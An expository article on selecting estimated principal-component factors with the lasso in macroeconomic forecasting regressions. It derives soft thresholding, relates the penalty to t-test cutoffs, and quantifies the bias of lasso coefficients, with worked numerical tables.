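# Lasso selection of factors in forecasting regressions, and the bias of the lasso estimate

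## Forecasting from estimated factors, and why some should be left out

Lasso selection of factors is a method for forecasting one time series from a large collection of others. The forecaster compresses the collection into a few estimated factors, each a weighted sum of the observed series, and regresses the target on them. The lasso, a penalty on the absolute size of the regression coefficients, removes some factors by setting their coefficients to exactly zero. It also biases the remaining coefficients, making them too close to zero on average.

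Most of this research is in macroeconomics, where the target might be industrial production, employment or inflation. In *FRED-MD*, McCracken and Ng (2015) describe the standard public dataset for the United States, which they assembled from 134 monthly series on output, jobs, housing, interest rates, prices and financial markets. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page lists a new version for every month up to June 2026.

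### Too many predictors for least squares

The obvious way to use all these series is ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared differences between the target's actual and fitted values. With a few hundred observations, it works well for five predictors but poorly for a hundred or more.

If the same economy could produce many samples, each would give a somewhat different estimate of a coefficient. The *bias* of the estimate is its average over those samples minus the true coefficient. Its *variance* measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. The *standard error* is the square root of the variance, in practice itself estimated, and gives the typical size of that scatter. The *t statistic* is the estimate divided by its standard error. When the true coefficient is zero, the t statistic is above 2 or below −2 in only about one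 sample in twenty. The expected squared error of an estimate equals its variance plus the square of its bias, so an unbiased estimate with a large variance can still be far from the true coefficient.

Estimating many coefficients by least squares adds error to a forecast. In the simplest case, the predictors have unit variance and are uncorrelated in the sample. Each estimated coefficient then has variance sigma²/T, where T is the number of observations and sigma² is the variance of the part of the target that no predictor explains. Together, N coefficients add about N·sigma²/T to the expected squared forecast error. Even in this favourable case, using 100 predictors with 200 months of data raises the expected squared error by half above its unavoidable level, sigma².

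When N exceeds T, least squares has no unique answer, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly. Forecasters do run into this. James Stock and Mark Watson's 2002 paper *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* forecast industrial production twelve months ahead from 149 monthly series, and its first regression had 121 months of data. The standard method of factor forecasting goes back to *Diffusion Indexes*, a working paper that Stock and Watson circulated in August 1998 and later turned into two journal articles.

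Searching for the best subset of the series is also impractical. Bai and Ng (2006) point out in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors* that N predictors without a natural order form 2^N possible subsets. For their 132 series, the number of subsets has forty digits.

Adding a predictor never worsens a regression's fit to the data used to estimate it, even if the predictor is useless, so that fit is a poor guide to which factors to include. Forecasters therefore test *out of sample*. Starting from January 1970, Stock and Watson estimated everything from data up to that month, forecast the next twelve months and recorded the error. They then moved forward one month and repeated the process, through the end of 1997. The average of the squared errors is the mean squared forecast error, and its square root is the RMSFE. The RMSFE is usually reported as a ratio to that of an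 autoregression, which forecasts the target from its own past values. The exercise only approximates real-time forecasting, since the historical figures in such datasets include revisions that were not available in 1970.

### The factor model

Factor forecasting rests on the idea that a hundred economic series do not move in a hundred independent ways. In a recession, factory output, hours worked and new orders all fall together. The model has two equations, one for the panel of observed series and one for the target, with every series measured as a deviation from its mean:

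x(i,t) = l(i,1)·f(1,t) + … + l(i,r)·f(r,t) + u(i,t)

y(t+h) = beta_1·f(1,t) + … + beta_r·f(r,t) + e(t+h)

x(i,t) is the value of series i in month t. The f's are the *factors*, unobserved series that move many observed series together. The loading l(i,j) is the response of series i to factor j, and u(i,t) is the part specific to series i. In the second equation, the values of the same r factors in month t predict the target h months later, and e(t+h) is the part they don't predict.

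The second equation is a *direct* forecast: it links today's factors to the outcome h months later in one step. For industrial production, Stock and Watson, in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, also from 2002, define the target as

y(t+h) = (1200/h)·ln(IP(t+h)/IP(t)),

which is growth over the next h months at an annual percentage rate. The alternative is to model how the factors evolve from month to month and roll that model forward h times. Stock and Watson decided against it because it needs many more estimated parameters. The direct method has a cost of its own. Two twelve-month growth rates that start a month apart share eleven months, so neighbouring errors are correlated and the standard errors have to allow for it.

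Since nobody observes the factors, the forecaster needs stand-ins, and the usual choice is *principal components*. These are the factors and loadings that leave the smallest total squared gap between the panel and its fitted values. Each component is a weighted sum of the observed series:

g(j,t) = w(1,j)·x(1,t) + … + w(N,j)·x(N,t)

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the panel's series that has the largest variance, given a fixed total for the squared weights. The second has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The weights are eigenvectors of the panel's covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the components' variances. Forecasters first scale every series to unit variance so that a series in large units doesn't dominate the sum.

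A weighted sum of the series can recover the unobserved factors because the peculiar parts u(i,t) are mostly unrelated across series, so they tend to cancel in a sum over a hundred of them and leave the common part. Having many series therefore helps here, although it makes least squares fail. Stock and Watson proved that as both N and T grow, the components approach the true factors, apart from their signs, and the resulting forecast approaches the one a forecaster would make with the true factors. Their proof holds without any limit on N relative to T.

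After rescaling to unit variance the components are *orthonormal*: uncorrelated with one another in the sample, each with variance one. This makes the regression of y(t+h) on the g's, the *factor forecasting regression*, unusually simple. The least-squares coefficient on factor j is

b_j = (1/T)·Σ g(j,t)·y(t+h),

where the sum runs over the T months with a known outcome. No other factor appears in the formula. Dropping factor 3 leaves b_1 and b_2 exactly as they were, which is never true of the original series with their heavy correlations.

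### Large in the panel, useless for the target

The formula for the components does not include the forecast target, y, so the same panel gives the same factors whether the target is inflation or employment. *Variable Selection in Macroeconomic Forecasting with Many Predictors* (2020) raises this point against the standard approach. The components are ordered by how much of the panel they explain, and *Revisiting Asymptotic Theory for Principal Component Estimators of Approximate Factor Models* (2023) observes that this order may not match their power to forecast a particular series.

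The algebra shows how loose the connection is. With orthonormal factors, the variance of the target splits into

beta_1² + … + beta_r² + sigma².

Factor j contributes beta_j², which doesn't depend on its share of the panel's variance. The largest coefficient can belong to a factor that explains 3% of that variance, even when one that explains 14% has a coefficient of zero. *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) gave four examples in which low-variance components mattered as much as high-variance ones, to counter what Jolliffe saw as a growing misconception that they rarely do.

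In Stock and Watson's panel of 215 series, the first component accounts for 13.7% of the total variance and the second for 8.5%. The first mainly tracks output and employment, yet when used alone to forecast industrial production twelve months ahead, it gave a mean squared error 3% higher than the autoregression's. Adding the second component brought the error to 45% below the autoregression's. The second component tracks interest rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation. It may be that the first describes where the economy is now, while the second contains more information about where it is going. For consumer price inflation, by contrast, one factor together with past inflation did slightly better than two and clearly better than three.

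A factor's usefulness can also change over time. McCracken and Ng found that the second factor in their data improved forecasts of production and employment over the whole period from 1970 to 2014 but helped much less in the later years. In one comparison, adding it to the twelve-month production forecast raised the mean squared error from 9.22 to 11.20.

Leaving out a factor can therefore improve the forecast. Keeping factor j and estimating its coefficient by least squares adds about sigma²/T to the expected squared forecast error, while dropping it adds beta_j². Keeping the factor therefore improves the forecast only if its true coefficient is larger, in absolute value, than its standard error, sigma/√T. If sigma = 1 and T = 400, the standard error is 0.05. For a factor with a true coefficient of 0.03, keeping it adds 0.0025 to the expected squared error and dropping it adds 0.0009, so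 the forecast is better without it even though it predicts the target. With a true coefficient of 0.2, dropping the factor adds 0.04, sixteen times as much as keeping it. In practice, the forecaster doesn't know beta_j and has only the noisy estimate b_j.

Common methods of choosing components can keep a useless one because it ranks high and drop a useful one because it ranks low. Stock and Watson used a statistical criterion that weighs fit against the number of coefficients to choose how many components to include, from one to twelve, but they always took them in order, so including the fifth meant including the first four. Other criteria estimate the number of factors in the panel without using the target. McCracken and Ng used one of these and found eight factors.

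Researchers disagree about how often this matters in practice. In *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (2012), Stock and Watson used 143 quarterly US series to test several methods, not including the lasso, that can give weight to components far down the list. For most targets, these methods did no better than a regression on the first few components. The theoretical case for selection is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps with every macroeconomic series, and the case is strongest when the forecaster has reason to doubt the ranking of the components.

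### The lasso

Choosing factors one by one with a t test is possible, but it is an all-or-nothing procedure: a small change in the data can push a factor across the line and move the forecast abruptly. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, had this instability in mind when he proposed the lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". (Geophysicists had used the same kind of penalty a decade earlier.) Applied to factors, the lasso chooses trial coefficients a_1, …, a_r to minimise

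(1/T)·Σ [y(t+h) − a_1·g(1,t) − … − a_r·g(r,t)]² + lambda·(|a_1| + … + |a_r|).

The left-hand part is the average squared error that least squares minimises. The right-hand part is the *penalty*, and the forecaster sets its strength by choosing the number lambda. At lambda = 0 the estimates are the same as those from least squares. As lambda rises, the coefficients shrink and more of them reach zero, until all are zero. Tibshirani capped the sum of the absolute coefficients instead of adding a penalty, which is equivalent because every cap corresponds to some lambda. Values of lambda are not always comparable between papers. Bai and Ng sum the squared errors, whereas the formula above averages them, so their lambda has to be T times as large to give the same coefficients.

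The lasso can set coefficients to exactly zero because it penalises their absolute values. Ridge regression, an older method, penalises their squares. The square of a tiny number is negligible, so shrinking a small coefficient the rest of the way to zero barely reduces the ridge penalty. The lasso penalty falls at the same rate all the way to zero.

Tibshirani presented the lasso as a way to accept a little bias in return for a larger cut in variance. In his example using data on prostate cancer patients, the lasso kept three of eight clinical measurements, the same three that a search for the best subset kept. The subset search tended to give them larger coefficients than the full least-squares regression did, while the lasso gave them smaller ones. He also assumed that observations are independent given the predictors, which is not true of overlapping twelve-month growth rates.

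### Selecting series or selecting factors

Forecasters combine the lasso with principal components in two ways that are easy to confuse, since both produce a "lasso factor forecast".

Bai and Ng (2008) use the lasso before extracting any factors. They use a closely related algorithm to rank 132 series by how well each helps to predict the target given the others, and keep the top 30. They then compute principal components from those 30 series, choose among the first ten components with a statistical criterion, and estimate the forecasting regression by least squares. The components depend on the target because the series were chosen to predict it. *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components* (2019) follows the same order of steps for the components of GDP.

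The other use, which concerns us here, applies the lasso *after* the factors have been estimated. A recent example is Gao and Tsay's *Supervised Dynamic PCA* (2023), which uses 123 series from FRED-MD. They replace each series with its own fitted prediction of the target, extract components from these predictions, and then run the lasso on the components. They use the lasso because perhaps only some of the factors predict the target, and nobody knows in advance how many to include. They suggest including more factors than seem necessary and letting the penalty remove the surplus. *Factor models and variable selection in high-dimensional regression analysis* (2012) takes a hybrid approach, adding principal components to the regression as extra predictors and running the lasso on the enlarged set.

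Extracting a dozen orthonormal components before applying the lasso avoids two problems that arise when it is applied directly to the original economic series. Those series are highly correlated, and the lasso tends to pick one more or less arbitrarily from a group of near-duplicates. It also cannot select more than T series when N is larger than T.

The two uses differ most in how bias affects the forecast. Bai and Ng use the lasso step only to rank the series and then discard its coefficients, so the shrinkage in those coefficients does not carry over into the forecast. When the lasso is applied to the factors themselves, its coefficients are the weights in the forecast. If the penalty has cut the coefficient on the main factor by a third, the forecast responds to that factor a third less than it would under least squares, and in a month when the factor points to a deep recession, the forecast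 will show a milder one.

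## How the penalty decides which factors stay

With orthonormal factors, the lasso estimate has an exact formula that takes only a few lines to derive. Multiply out the squared error in the lasso objective. The factors have unit variance and no correlation with one another in the sample, so every product of two different factors averages to zero, and the objective becomes

constant + Σ [(a_j − b_j)² + lambda·|a_j|],

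where b_j is the least-squares coefficient on factor j and the constant does not involve the a's. Each factor now has a bracket of its own, so one problem with r unknowns has turned into r problems with one unknown each.

Suppose b_j is positive. A negative a_j makes both terms in the bracket larger than a_j = 0 does, so only zero and positive values are candidates. Raising a_j slightly above zero lowers the squared term at the rate 2·b_j and raises the penalty at the rate lambda. If b_j is at most lambda/2, the move gains nothing and the best choice is zero. If b_j is larger, a_j should rise until gain and cost balance, at a_j = b_j − lambda/2. A negative b_j gives the mirror image. In one line, the lasso estimate is

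sign(b_j)·(|b_j| − lambda/2)₊,

where the subscript plus means "or zero, if the bracket is negative". This is *soft thresholding*. Robert Tibshirani derived it in the original lasso paper and noticed that Donoho and Johnstone had proposed the same rule for a different problem, estimating a curve from noisy data.

*Hard thresholding* sets the same small coefficients to zero but leaves the others at b_j. For orthonormal factors, this is equivalent to searching for the best subset, because the best subset of size k consists of the k factors with the largest |b_j|. A search that is infeasible for 132 raw series therefore only requires sorting the factors by |b_j|. The lasso selects factors in the same order. When the lasso and the best-subset search pick the same number of factors, they pick the same ones and differ only in the coefficients they assign.

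Whether the shift is lambda/2 or lambda also depends on how a paper scales the objective. *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* (Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2007) adds the penalty to the sum of squared errors, so the shift in its formulas is lambda/2. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012, a different Tibshirani from the lasso's inventor) adds it to half that sum, so the shift is lambda. With T = 400, a lambda of 0.20 in the notation used here gives the same estimates as a lambda of 80 in the 2007 paper and 40 in the 2012 paper. Much software halves the *average* squared error, so the equivalent lambda is 0.10 and the shift is again lambda.

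### The threshold as a t test

A threshold of lambda/2 is hard to judge without knowing how noisy the coefficients are. If the forecast errors are independent with variance sigma², the standard error of every b_j is sigma/√T. Dividing both sides of |b_j| > lambda/2 by that standard error shows that the lasso keeps factor j when

|t_j| > c, where c = √T·lambda/(2·sigma).

So the lasso keeps exactly the factors that would pass a t test with cutoff c. The cutoff for a given lambda depends on the sample size and sigma. With sigma = 1, a lambda of 0.20 means a cutoff of 1 in a sample of 100 months, 2 in a sample of 400 and 4 in a sample of 1,600. Doubling sigma halves the cutoff.

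The soft-thresholding formula holds in any sample with orthonormal factors. Reading c as a t-test cutoff also requires the standard error to be sigma/√T, which it usually isn't for a twelve-month growth rate. Overlapping outcomes produce correlated errors, which inflate the standard error on factors that themselves move slowly. Stock and Watson (2012) suggest that forecasts several periods ahead can use t statistics that allow for this correlation. The lasso has no such adjustment, since it compares b_j with lambda/2 whatever the standard error of b_j. Suppose the overlap doubles the standard error on one persistent factor from 0.05 to 0.10. A threshold of 0.10 is then one standard error for that factor and two for the rest. If the factor is useless, the lasso keeps it about 32% of the time instead of 5%.

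### Five coefficients, from the strictest penalty to none

Suppose T = 400 and sigma = 1, so each standard error is 0.05 and c is ten times lambda. Suppose also that the least-squares coefficients on five factors are 0.50, −0.30, 0.12, 0.08 and −0.03.

| Factor | b_j | t_j | Lasso, lambda = 0.10 (c = 1) | Lasso, lambda = 0.20 (c = 2) | Lasso, lambda = 0.30 (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
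| 2 | −0.30 | −6 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.03 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lasso keeps four, three and two factors under the three penalties. The *path* is the set of estimates for every possible lambda. When lambda is large, all five estimates are zero. As lambda decreases, factor j enters when lambda falls below 2·|b_j|, so factor 1 enters at 1.00, factor 2 at 0.60, factor 3 at 0.24, factor 4 at 0.16 and factor 5 at 0.06. Once a factor enters, it stays, and its coefficient grows in absolute value by 0.05 for every 0.10 that lambda falls, reaching its least-squares value at lambda = 0.

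At lambda = 0.20, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 0.62, compared with 1.03 for least squares. Robert Tibshirani's version, which caps this sum, would give the same estimates with a cap of 0.62.

Factor 3 shows why the lasso responds less abruptly than a t test to small changes in the data. If a new month of data lowers the factor's least-squares coefficient from 0.101 to 0.099, a t test with a cutoff of 2 changes the coefficient in the forecast from 0.101 to zero, while the lasso changes it from 0.001 to zero.

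### One multiplier for each method

Stock and Watson found a convenient way to line up several forecasting methods that work with orthonormal components. In large samples, each method produces a forecast of the form

Σ psi(t_j)·b_j·g(j,T),

where psi is a multiplier that depends only on the factor's t statistic (for some Bayesian methods, on a slightly rescaled one). Least squares has psi = 1 for every factor. For the t test, psi is 1 if |t_j| exceeds the cutoff and 0 otherwise. They refer to Robert Tibshirani's formula for the lasso, and its multiplier follows from dividing the soft-thresholding formula by b_j:

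psi(t_j) = (1 − c/|t_j|)₊.

Ridge regression doesn't fit the pattern of looking at t, since with orthonormal factors it multiplies every coefficient by the same number. *Bagging*, which averages the t-test forecast over many resampled versions of the data, comes closer. With a cutoff of 2, the multipliers for the five factors are:

| Method | Factor 1, \|t\| = 10 | Factor 2, \|t\| = 6 | Factor 3, \|t\| = 2.4 | Factor 4, \|t\| = 1.6 | Factor 5, \|t\| = 0.6 |
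|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bagging | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Lasso | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

Bagging smooths the jump in the t test by letting weak factors in at reduced weight, and it leaves strong factors alone. The lasso smooths the jump from the other side: it keeps the weak factors out and pays for continuity by cutting the coefficients of the factors it keeps, even one with a t statistic of 10. (The next section works out the size of the resulting bias.)

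A forecaster can also choose factors by sorting them by |t_j| and applying the Akaike information criterion, a standard score that weighs fit against the number of coefficients. In large samples, this is equivalent to a t test with a cutoff of √2, or about 1.41. In the example, that cutoff corresponds to a lambda of 0.14 and keeps four factors.

### Useless factors that get through

A factor with a true coefficient of zero still has a non-zero b_j in any finite sample. When the errors are normal, its t statistic follows the standard normal distribution, so it gets past the cutoff with probability 2·(1 − Phi(c)), where Phi is the normal distribution function. With m irrelevant factors, the lasso keeps on average

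2m·(1 − Phi(c))

of them. For m = 20 this gives 6.3 at c = 1, 0.9 at c = 2 and 0.05 at c = 3. Even at c = 2, which many people would consider a respectable test, the chance of keeping at least one useless factor out of 20 is about 60%. A higher cutoff costs relevant factors, though. One whose true coefficient is 0.12 gets past a cutoff of 2 in about two samples out of three, but past a cutoff of 3 in barely more than one in four.

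Selecting a useless factor does less damage with the lasso than with a t test, and the difference can be measured in *degrees of freedom*. The degrees of freedom of a fit are the covariances between each observed value of the target and its fitted value, summed over the sample and divided by sigma². They measure how closely the fit follows the noise. Least squares with r predictors has r degrees of freedom. On average, each degree of freedom adds 2·sigma²/T to the gap between the mean squared error on new outcomes at the same factor values and the mean squared error in the estimation sample.

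Zou and colleagues proved that the lasso's degrees of freedom equal the expected number of non-zero coefficients, so counting those coefficients gives an unbiased estimate. A method that searches for its predictors would normally be expected to have more degrees of freedom than coefficients. Zou and colleagues give the example of running a regression on the one predictor most correlated with the target, which uses more than one degree of freedom because choosing the predictor already fits some of the noise. *Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie, Johnstone and Tibshirani, 2004) had reported the lasso result from computer experiments, without a proof. The original proof requires that no predictor be an exact combination of the others, a condition that *The degrees of freedom of the Lasso for general design matrix* (Dossal, Kachour and colleagues, 2011) removed.

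Ryan Tibshirani's explanation, in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014), is that shrinkage exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search. This is easy to check with orthonormal factors. If b_j changes by a small amount, the lasso estimate changes by the same amount when the factor is in the model and doesn't change when it is out. Under normal errors, by a theorem of Charles Stein's, the degrees of freedom are the expected sum of these rates of change, which is the expected number of factors kept.

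Hard thresholding does not shrink the coefficients it keeps, so nothing offsets the degrees of freedom added by selection. By the formula in the same paper, each irrelevant factor adds a further 2c·phi(c) degrees of freedom, where phi is the normal density. At c = 2 with 20 useless factors, both methods keep 0.9 of them on average, but the lasso uses 0.9 degrees of freedom and the t test uses 5.2. Useless factors pass a t test when the noise in b_j is unusually large. The t test puts all of that noise into the forecast, while the lasso puts in only the part above the threshold.

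These results assume independent normal errors, fixed predictors and a lambda set in advance. In forecasting regressions, overlapping outcomes make the errors correlated, lags of the target are not fixed predictors, and a lambda chosen from the same data is not set in advance. So for a twelve-month forecast, the count of non-zero coefficients is better treated as a rough guide.

### When lags make the regressors correlated

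The analysis so far assumes uncorrelated regressors, but principal components are uncorrelated only within the same month. Gao and Tsay allow earlier values of the factors into the forecasting equation, and a slow-moving factor is highly correlated with its own value a month before. Forecasters also often include past values of the target, which are correlated with the factors. When regressors are correlated, the objective no longer splits into a separate problem for each coefficient.

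A pair of *optimality conditions* replaces soft thresholding. These conditions concern the average product of each regressor and the lasso's residual, (1/T)·Σ g(j,t)·e(t+h), where the residual e(t+h) is the target minus the lasso's fitted value.

- If the coefficient on regressor j is not zero, this average is exactly lambda/2 in absolute value and has the same sign as the coefficient.
- If the coefficient is zero, the average is at most lambda/2 in absolute value.

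A set of coefficients solves the lasso problem if and only if it meets both conditions for every regressor. With orthonormal factors, the average product of factor j and the residual is b_j minus the lasso estimate, which gives soft thresholding again. With correlated regressors, whether a variable stays depends on what it explains beyond the others already included.

For example, suppose a factor's current value has an average product of 0.50 with the target, last month's value has one of 0.42, and the two values have a correlation of 0.8. If they were uncorrelated, the lag would enter at lambda = 0.84. But the current value enters first, at lambda = 1.00, and as its coefficient grows it accounts for most of what the lag could have explained, so the lag enters only at lambda = 0.20. The lasso's selection also no longer matches that of a t test. In a least-squares regression on both values,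 again with T = 400 and sigma = 1, the lag has a coefficient of 0.056 and a t statistic of 0.67. At lambda = 0.15, the lasso keeps the lag, although a t test with the corresponding cutoff of c = 1.5 would drop it.

With three or more correlated regressors, a variable can enter and then leave as the penalty falls. Suppose past growth of the target has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two factors, which are uncorrelated with each other, and that least squares on all three gives coefficients of −0.05 for past growth and 0.50 for each factor. Past growth partly captures both factors, so it enters first, at lambda = 1.10, with a positive coefficient. The two factors enter at 0.70. As their coefficients grow, they account for more of what past growth was capturing, and its coefficient shrinks to zero at 0.14. Past growth stays out until lambda is about 0.013, then returns with a negative sign.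 For most of the path, the lasso either leaves past growth out or gives it the opposite sign from least squares.

Robert Tibshirani pointed out in 1996 that such sign changes can happen when there are more than two predictors and they are at least moderately correlated. Ryan Tibshirani adds in his lecture notes, *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, that a single lasso coefficient can even be larger than the least-squares coefficient on the same selected variables. With correlated regressors, then, only the sum of the coefficients' absolute values is certain to be smaller than in that least-squares fit.

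A forecaster can still compute the whole path with little computation, because between entries and exits every coefficient is a straight-line function of lambda. The *least-angle* algorithm uses this fact. It starts with all coefficients at zero and adds the regressor with the largest average product with the target. It then adjusts the coefficients of the included variables so that their average products with the residual stay equal in absolute value as they shrink. At each stage it calculates the lambda at which an outside variable would match those inside, and the lambda at which an included coefficient would reach zero. The higher of the two comes first, so the algorithm adds or drops that variable and then changes the direction in which the coefficients move. The original least-angle method never drops a variable, and adding the drop rule makes it trace the lasso path. *Forward stagewise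 regression and the monotone lasso* (2007) puts the computation for the modified version at the same order as one least-squares fit.

Factors seem to leave rarely after entering when there are few regressors. In the standard test data, on 442 diabetes patients with ten predictors, *Least Angle Regression* reports that a single variable left and came back one step later, so the lasso path took 12 steps instead of 10. With 64 predictors, made by adding squares and products of the original ten, it took 103 steps instead of 64. For the worst case, Ryan Tibshirani cites a proof by Mairal and Yu that for any number p of regressors there are data for which the path has (3^p + 1)/2 steps, which is 29,525 for p = 10. When the factors are orthonormal, the path always takes one step per factor.

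Stock and Watson avoid the problem for lags of the target. Before extracting components, they regress the target and every series in the panel on the target's current value and its three previous values, and keep only the residuals. The components of those residuals are orthonormal and uncorrelated with the lags, so a rule applied factor by factor is exact again. The lags stay in the forecast unpenalized, which seems right for variables no one intends to drop. Lagged factors are harder to handle this way because the aim is to use the data to select among them.

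### Components that keep their own variance

The cutoff c is the same for every factor only if the forecaster has rescaled the components to unit variance. Skipping that step makes no difference to a least-squares forecast, but it changes the lasso's choices. A component with a large variance needs only a small coefficient to have a given effect on the forecast, and the penalty falls on the coefficient. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, give the solution for uncorrelated predictors with unequal variances, and in the notation used here it means that a component with variance v_j faces a cutoff of

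c_j = √T·lambda/(2·sigma·√v_j) = c/√v_j.

In Stock and Watson's panel of 215 series, the first two components account for 13.7% and 8.5% of the variance. If lambda sets the t statistic needed for selection at 1 for the first component, the cutoff is 1.27 for the second and 3.7 for a component that accounts for 1% of the variance. Running the lasso on unscaled components therefore brings back the ranking by variance that selection was meant to avoid.

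Larsson and Wallin also show how much scaling can matter on real data, though their predictors were not components. They ran the lasso twice on each of four public datasets, once with each predictor divided by its standard deviation and once with each divided by its largest absolute value. On one dataset, a set of chemical compounds, the five predictors with the largest coefficients under the first scaling all had coefficients of exactly zero under the second.

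## Why the lasso coefficients are biased, and by how much

At lambda = 0.20, the lasso cuts factor 1's coefficient in the five-coefficient example from 0.50 to 0.40, although a t statistic of 10 leaves no real doubt that the factor matters. The lasso shrinks every coefficient it keeps by the same 0.10, which is 20% of factor 1's coefficient, 33% of factor 2's and 83% of factor 3's. When the cutoff is a t statistic of 2, a factor loses a tenth of its coefficient even if its t statistic is 20.

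### A penalty with the same slope everywhere

The lasso shrinks the coefficients of strong factors no less than those of weak ones, because the slope of the penalty is constant. Raising a coefficient from 0.49 to 0.50 adds as much penalty as raising it from 0.01 to 0.02, so the cut is lambda/2 whether b_j is 0.12 or 12.

Ridge regression instead shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion, as Robert Tibshirani points out. The slope of its penalty, 2·lambda·a_j, grows with the coefficient, and the estimate is b_j/(1 + lambda). A ridge penalty of 0.25 shrinks the coefficient on factor 1 from 0.50 to 0.40, as the lasso does, but it shrinks the coefficient on factor 3 only from 0.12 to 0.096, while the lasso shrinks it to 0.02. Ridge shrinks a coefficient of 2 by 0.40, more than the 0.10 under the lasso.

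Fan and Li (2001), in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, wanted a penalty that gives nearly unbiased estimates of large coefficients, exact zeros for small ones, and estimates that change continuously with the data. In the notation used here, the gap between b_j and a non-zero estimate is half the slope of the penalty at that estimate. If the penalty flattens out, so that its slope is zero for large coefficients, the gap closes and the estimate is simply b_j. The lasso penalty never flattens out. Among penalties of the form lambda·|a_j|^q, only the lasso gives both exact zeros and continuity, and Fan and Li describe the constant shift as the drawback that comes with these properties.

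A forecaster can't avoid this bias without giving up *convexity*. A convex penalty has a slope that never falls as the coefficient grows, which guarantees that an algorithm can't get stuck in a false minimum of the lasso objective. To set small coefficients to zero, the penalty must have a positive slope just above zero. Because the slope never falls, it is at least that steep for large coefficients too. Any convex penalty that drops orthonormal factors with |b_j| below 0.10 therefore shrinks large coefficients by at least 0.10. The lasso shrinks them by exactly 0.10, the smallest bias possible for a convex penalty with that threshold.

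Hagiwara (2016), in *Adaptive scaling for soft-thresholding estimator*, attributes the bias to the use of one parameter, lambda, to set both the threshold and the amount of shrinkage. Raising lambda to exclude more useless factors also shrinks the coefficients on useful ones more.

### The average over many samples

The bias is the average difference between the lasso estimate and the true coefficient over all samples, so it can differ from a cut of 0.10 in one sample. The least-squares coefficient varies from sample to sample, and in some samples the lasso drops the factor altogether. For normal errors, the bias has an exact formula.

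Measure everything in standard errors. The t statistic is then normal with variance one and mean m = √T·beta_j/sigma, the true coefficient in standard errors. The lasso estimate is t − c when t is above c, t + c when t is below −c, and zero in between. Averaging the first piece over the normal distribution gives

(m − c)·Phi(m − c) + phi(m − c),

where Phi and phi are again the normal distribution function and density. The piece below −c is the mirror image. Adding the two gives the average lasso estimate:

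(m − c)·Phi(m − c) + phi(m − c) + (m + c)·Phi(−m − c) − phi(m + c).

The bias is this expression minus m. Susmann, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotically Efficient Data-adaptive Penalized Shrinkage Estimation with Application to Causal Inference*, give an equivalent formula and one for the variance. They needed both to estimate the effect of a treatment in many groups at once.

The table below applies these formulas with c = 2. Its last two columns compare the lasso's mean squared error with that of a t test with the same cutoff. The bias is in standard errors and the other columns are in squared standard errors. On this scale, least squares has no bias and a mean squared error of 1 in every row.

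| True coefficient m | Lasso bias | Lasso variance | Lasso mean squared error | t-test mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 1 | −0.92 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 1.26 |
| 2 | −1.60 | 0.34 | 2.90 | 2.50 |
| 3 | −1.92 | 0.75 | 4.42 | 2.03 |
| 4 | −1.99 | 0.96 | 4.93 | 1.23 |
| 10 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

The lasso estimate of an irrelevant factor's coefficient has no bias because its positive and negative errors cancel. The bias grows with the true coefficient but never exceeds c in size, because the lasso never moves a coefficient by more than c. It has almost reached this limit by m = 3. For a strong factor, the bias is therefore −c standard errors, or −lambda/2 in the original units.

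The t test is also biased, because it sometimes sets the estimate to zero when the true coefficient is not zero. According to lecture slides from ETH Zurich, hard thresholding in general is biased, though less than the lasso. At m = 3, the bias is −0.23 for the t test and −1.92 for the lasso.

These averages include the samples in which the lasso drops the factor. The averages are higher in the samples where the factor stays in, because it stays in only when its estimate is large. A factor with m = 1 passes a cutoff of 2 in about 16% of samples. In those samples its least-squares coefficient averages 2.5 standard errors, two and a half times the true value, and its lasso coefficient averages 0.5, half the true value. Some shrinkage is reasonable for weak factors, because they are selected only when chance inflates their estimates. But the lasso shrinks strong factors by the same amount, even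 though they would be selected without that inflation.

More data removes the bias only if the forecaster lowers lambda as the sample grows. With sigma = 1 and c held at 2, the bias on a strong factor is −0.10 in a sample of 400 and −0.05 in a sample of 1,600, which is two standard errors in each case. With lambda held at 0.20, the bias is −0.10 in both samples. Gao and Tsay prove a related result for their factor forecasts, that with probability approaching one, the distance between the lasso coefficients and the true ones is at most a constant times lambda. A bound of this kind can't be much tighter, because in the orthonormal case with k strong factors, the bias alone puts the average estimate (lambda/2)·√k away from the truth.

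The lasso shrinks a strong factor's coefficient by lambda/2 even if the errors are not normal or independent, so the bias does not depend on those assumptions. However, the size of the squared bias relative to the variance does depend on them. With a standard error of 0.05, a cut of 0.10 makes the squared bias four times the variance. If overlapping outcomes double the standard error to 0.10, the two are equal.

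### When the regressors are correlated

When lags make the regressors correlated, the cut is no longer the same for each. Let C be the sample covariance matrix of the regressors the lasso selects, all scaled to unit variance, and let s list the signs of their lasso coefficients, +1 or −1. Ryan Tibshirani derives the result from the optimality conditions. In the scaling used here, the lasso coefficients equal the least-squares coefficients on the same selected regressors plus a shift of

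−(lambda/2)·C⁻¹·s.

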